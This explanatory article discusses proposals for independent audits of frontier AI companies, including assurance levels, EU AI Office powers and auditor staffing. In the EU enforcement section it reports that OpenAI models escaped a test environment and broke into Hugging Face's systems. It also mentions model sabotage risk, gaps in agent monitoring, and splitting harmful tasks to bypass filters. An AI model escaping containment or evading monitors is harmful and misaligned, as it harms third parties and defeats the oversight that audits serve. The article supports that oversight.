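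Many of the authors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, that evaluate or insure AI and could gain from a larger market for audits. But they criticise current evaluations, including some that their own organisations carry out.

### Auditing a company instead of a model

The proposal covers companies that develop "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best ones on a broad set of capability tests. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

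- people misusing the system, for example for cyberattacks
- the system doing something that neither its developer nor its user intended, such as deleting important files
- theft of models and data, or tampering with them
- harm that grows out of how people relate to AI, such as emotional dependence

Slower social changes, such as people losing skills because they leave the work to AI, are outside the scope.

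Brundage and colleagues argue that an accurate test of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company. They call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen. The auditor may examine the company's safest product while its staff use an internal model with fewer safeguards. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the test. Safe parts may combine into an unsafe whole, for example when a user splits a harmful task into several harmless-looking requests. The public service may be secure while the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, are easy to steal, so that a thief could run the model without the company's safeguards.

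Auditors would examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Hardware records could reveal an undisclosed model, because training a large one takes so much computing that omitting it would leave some of the hardware's use unexplained.

### Four levels of assurance

The proposal grades audits by "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which describe how sure the auditor is of its findings, not how safe the company is. An auditor could therefore report with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

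| Level | Time | Access | Independence | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an online interface, with and without filters; a few internal documents | Auditors disclose conflicts of interest | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Part of the model's inner workings; samples of training and test records; interviews across the company | Waiting periods for people who change sides; no heavy dependence on one client | $1 million or more |
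| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, processes and relevant staff | Someone other than the audited company pays | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Several separate teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor tests one system and relies largely on the company's statements for the rest. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion in which three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can "reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". That conclusion does not show what a more skilled team could have found in three months.

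AAL-2 auditors repeat some of the company's tests, ask staff how they make decisions in practice, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose carelessness and selective reporting. But auditors at both AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, the same assumption TÜV Rheinland's auditors made at PIP's implant factory.

AAL-3 auditors would detect most attempts at concealment. AAL-4 is for situations where that is not enough, such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, in which each side would expect the other to cheat. AAL-4 is modeled on the verification of arms-control treaties.

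Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, soon, AAL-2 for those closest to the state of the art. In January, they considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year. With large investments, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. The last two dates look optimistic, because auditors at these levels have to establish that nobody is hiding anything important and, as Brundage and colleagues point out, an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.

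Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true, for example because the company has released a new version or relaxed a filter. DNV's continuous assurance follows the same idea. This approach depends on agreement about which changes are important, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is none yet for AI.

### Lessons from aviation and accounting

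The proposal draws on food safety, product testing, aviation, computer security, financial auditing and other fields. It does not draw on ship classification, although a classification society can withdraw a ship's class between surveys, much as a certificate can expire when conditions change.

The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning about self-certification. The American regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts itself before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure" from management. The regulator delegated so much partly because it struggled to keep enough experts of its own, and public inspectors of AI would have the same problem.

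Enron, which collapsed after an accounting scandal, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues would therefore keep auditing separate from consulting, as ISO 42006 does for management-system certifiers. They also want auditors to avoid depending on one client, which is difficult in such a small industry. Financial auditors often treat it as a warning sign when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers, all paying the same fee, would need ten clients to keep each at 10%, and ten could be most of the companies at the frontier.

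The paper lists several alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor, including payment by insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator. It does not choose one, because there is little evidence on which works best, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026. Central payment was only one part of the reform in Gujarat, so a levy alone might achieve less.

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems, and a good tester combines small weaknesses that someone following a checklist would not connect. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to attack AI models in the same way. However, a failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a government's hackers may have more time and skill than the testers.

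### A prototype for ordinary AI systems

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an assurance method for AI systems in general and reports a trial of it on two real ones. The assessor interviews everyone from the managers who ordered the system to the people it affects. The assessor then uses a scoring grid to rate each stage of the system's life, from the decision to use AI to monitoring in service, on a four-step scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". Each stage gets one rating for how people did the work and another for the result.

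The first pilot was on a large company's tool for labelling business documents. The researchers interviewed four employees and learned that managers had pushed for the tool because they wanted to show that the business was "doing something in the AI domain". The developers had not properly consulted the intended users, who disliked the tool, and it never went into service. A test of the tool's accuracy would not have revealed these problems. In the second pilot, seven people described a public agency's system for allocating housing assistance. One user of the system wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out.

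The pilots tested only part of the method. The researchers did not collect the data, performance results or documentation needed to rate the results as well as the process. They also applied their own method and revised it after the first pilot, so another assessor might have reached different conclusions. Six outside experts found the method usable, but they judged it after a ten-minute presentation. Part of the funding came from a university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that could sell such assurance.

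One expert pointed out that the method was less suitable for general-purpose AI. The researchers could ask what the labelling tool was for and whether its users wanted it, but the developer of a large language model cannot name all its purposes or users. The method would be more useful for a company that builds a particular product on such a model, and several experts suggested adding a role for these "integrators".

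Another expert could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. This may be too pessimistic about frontier developers, since several already invite outside evaluators, although the developers set most of the terms of those evaluations.

### What outside evaluators do now

Government institutes and a few non-profits test frontier models, often before release. Philanthropists and the developers themselves pay for most of the private work. The organisations are small. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20, while Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million. They estimate that the whole field employs a few hundred people.

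Third-party evaluations rarely last more than a few weeks, and some last only days. Most evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary user can. As of January 2026, the deepest private evaluations known to Brundage and colleagues also included access to some internal documents, the model's written reasoning, a version of the model with fewer refusals, and one staff interview. Evaluators had rarely, if ever, seen training data.

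Access can also be unreliable. A developer may update the model during the tests or switch to a weaker version when its servers are busy, without telling the evaluator. The evaluator might then publish a result for a mixture of models that no customer used.

These evaluations have still been useful. The British and American government institutes found problems that developers fixed before release. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has also read a confidential safety document in full and stated publicly whether the developer's redactions were reasonable, which nobody without access could have done. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

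Evaluators depend on developers for access to models as well as for money. Even a non-profit that takes no fee could lose access to the next model after a harsh report. In the inequality for certifiers, π would therefore include access alongside profit. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association founded in December 2025, has published a standard that calls for evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and refuse fees that depend on the result. The standard does not give evaluators a right to further access after an unfavorable report.

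### The European Commission as inspector

In the EU, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, through its AI Office, rather than using notified bodies. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and order companies to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing an information request.

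Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* reproduces the relevant part of the AI Act, which lets the AI Office evaluate a model in two situations rather than routinely inspect every model. The office may evaluate a model if a company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company complies with the law, or to investigate "systemic risks", particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

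According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the detailed rules for evaluations took effect on 10 August. They cover how companies must provide access and how the Commission chooses independent experts to act for it. The law firm CMS says the draft allowed the Commission to require access to source code, model weights and the computers that run the model. That access is closer to AAL-3 than to what most private evaluators get.

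The experts can come from the scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI companies and are paid under European Commission rules. They therefore have no client to please, unlike the notified bodies that assess medical devices.

On 24 August, the Commission sent companies its first formal requests for information, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and what they had changed afterwards, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The same newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three non-profits complain that the most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves. The non-profits call for the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

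In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times article that calls this a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. Brundage and colleagues propose auditing whole companies, and an auditor with that remit at OpenAI would have had a reason to look at the test environment.

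### What the code of practice asks for

Developers can use the code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says most developers of the most advanced models have signed the code. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it as of January 2026.

Companies that sign the code must have independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, including after release. The duty applies only if they can find qualified evaluators, so a shortage could excuse them, and a company that doesn't want an evaluator has little reason to search hard for one. The European Commission has been working with experts to define how qualified and independent evaluators must be. Strict criteria would keep out weak evaluators but would also make it easier for a company to report that it had found nobody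 suitable.

The Commission's own evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Suppose half of them worked on evaluations, while the other half handled information requests, incidents and legal proceedings. If each evaluation took six people three months, the unit could complete 12 a year. That might be enough to evaluate one model from each leading developer, but not to check every release or follow any company continuously. Outside experts could add capacity, but staff would still have to judge their work.

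Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. On the same assumptions, 160 people could complete about 53 evaluations a year.

### American proposals

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues find few substantive safety standards in existing laws, which generally require companies to have a safety policy but specify little of its content. An audit against such a policy, like an ISO 42001 audit, can only show that the company meets its own commitments.

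In October 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Without a licensing requirement, small specialist groups could start work quickly, which matters when the field has only a few hundred people. But a developer could also hire an evaluator with no relevant skill, and no authority could stop that evaluator from practising.

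Other proposals rely on licensed private verifiers. The government would set a maximum level of risk, and the verifiers would compete to find efficient ways of keeping developers below it. Competition could encourage better and cheaper tests. But if developers choose their own verifier, they could shop for a lenient one, as medical device manufacturers can. Licensing helps only if the government can identify lenient verifiers and is willing to act against them.

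Some proposals would also protect developers from certain lawsuits if they accept an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn against granting broad protection in return for a shallow audit, which would leave the public worse off than no audit. They suggest starting with government purchasing. A health ministry, for example, could buy only from developers that had passed an audit at a stated level. This would not affect developers that don't sell to the government.

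### Tests without limits or pass marks

General-purpose models have no fixed operational design domain or agreed pass mark, and developers mostly set their own thresholds for unacceptable risk. Bureau Veritas excluded language models from NI692.

General-purpose models have so many uses that an average failure rate is a poor guide to the failure rate in any one of them. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 questions drawn at random from ordinary use. This supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is dangerous. But if only one question in 1,000 concerns drug doses, the sample contains about three of them. At the same confidence level, three safe answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63% on drug-dose questions.

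Random sampling is even less useful for assessing the risk of deliberate misuse. If a safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting past it at least once. An auditor therefore also has to find out whether the company would notice the repeated attempts and close the account before one succeeds.

Companies add further risks when they build products on a model. A hospital might connect the model to patient records, and a bank might let it make payments. An audit of the model can measure how often it invents facts in general, but not whether staff at the hospital or bank will catch the errors. Brundage and colleagues accept that each sector will need its own assessments in addition to the audit of the developer.

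### Five months between versions

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Most notified bodies for medical devices need 13 to 18 months to issue a new certificate. A procedure of that length, started on the day Fable 5 was released, would end between July and December 2027. If new versions kept coming every five months, the certified model would by then be two or three versions behind.

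The comparison is a little unfair to notified bodies, which can assess a change to a certified product without repeating the whole assessment. But this would save little time with a new model, which still needs the full set of tests.

A six-week AAL-1 audit would fit between two versions. An audit before release would delay each model by more than a quarter of the interval between versions, unless the developer gave auditors an early version. If the audit took place after release, millions of people might use the model before the result came out. A four-month AAL-2 audit started at release would end about a month before the next version replaced the model.

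Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors review a company's management and security once or twice a year, test models at each major release, and use software to monitor continuously for smaller changes. The periodic review could use much of the existing practice of management-system certifiers, but the release tests need people who are much harder to find.

### How many auditors it would take

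The estimated costs of the audit levels give a rough idea of the staff required. The figures below assume that 12 frontier developers each make a major release every five months, or about 30 releases a year together. They also assume that one auditor costs $300,000 a year including overheads, that AAL-3 costs $5 million per company, and that 2,000 high-risk products built on these models each need half a year of one person's work.

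| Task | Number per year | Person-years for each | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 audit of every major release | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| AAL-2 audit of every developer | 12 | 3.3 | 40 |
| AAL-3 audit of every developer | 12 | 17 | 200 |
| Assessment of high-risk products built on the models | 2,000 | 0.5 | 1,000 |

By this estimate, the two lower levels together would need about 85 people. Today's few hundred evaluators could fill those roles if they gave up some of their other work, but AAL-3 would require most of those evaluators. Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates behind these figures are very uncertain. Doubling the costs would double the staff needed.

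These numbers are small compared with the almost 5,000 full-time-equivalent staff who assess medical devices for notified bodies. An AI auditor, however, may need to know how to uncover a dangerous ability that a model does not readily show, and most people with that skill work for the developers. Many also own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit but let other team members hold them if they disclose it.

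Assessing the products would take far more people than auditing the developers, but a larger share of the product assessors could be hospital engineers or bank examiners with some training in AI. A thorough audit of each developer could save them some work, because 2,000 assessors would not all have to repeat the same tests on a few models.

### Private auditors, public inspectors or both

Private auditors can come closer than governments to matching AI companies' salaries, and they can specialise in narrow subjects such as biological weapons. An auditor with several clients sees which safeguards work and can share what it learns. Brundage and colleagues also argue that a government with sole control over AI audits would gain a great deal of power over the technology. It could, for example, delay a critic's model or be lenient with one that its army uses.

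Public inspectors do not need an invitation. The Commission can demand access and fine a company that refuses, whereas METR can only ask. Public inspectors also do not lose income when they report a problem, and some can work with secret intelligence about how foreign states attack AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can hire more than 100 technical staff for this work, but the Commission has only 36 people, far fewer than it seems to need.

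Brundage and colleagues favour private audits under public supervision, as in American financial auditing. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. A similar body for AI could accredit auditors, repeat some of their audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. It would not remove auditors' incentive to please their clients. More than 20 years after Enron, the accounting board's inspectors still find auditors who tick boxes and pay too little attention to detail.

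The mixture looks like the best of the three, provided the public body tests models itself rather than only reading auditors' reports. This need not be expensive at the lowest level, AAL-1. Repeating 20% of the 30 yearly audits, the same share as in the Gujarat experiment, would mean six audits and require about nine staff, equal to a quarter of the Commission's present unit. Developers would have to preserve the exact version that the first auditor tested, including its filters and instructions. Otherwise, the second team could not tell a mistake in the audit from a change in the product.
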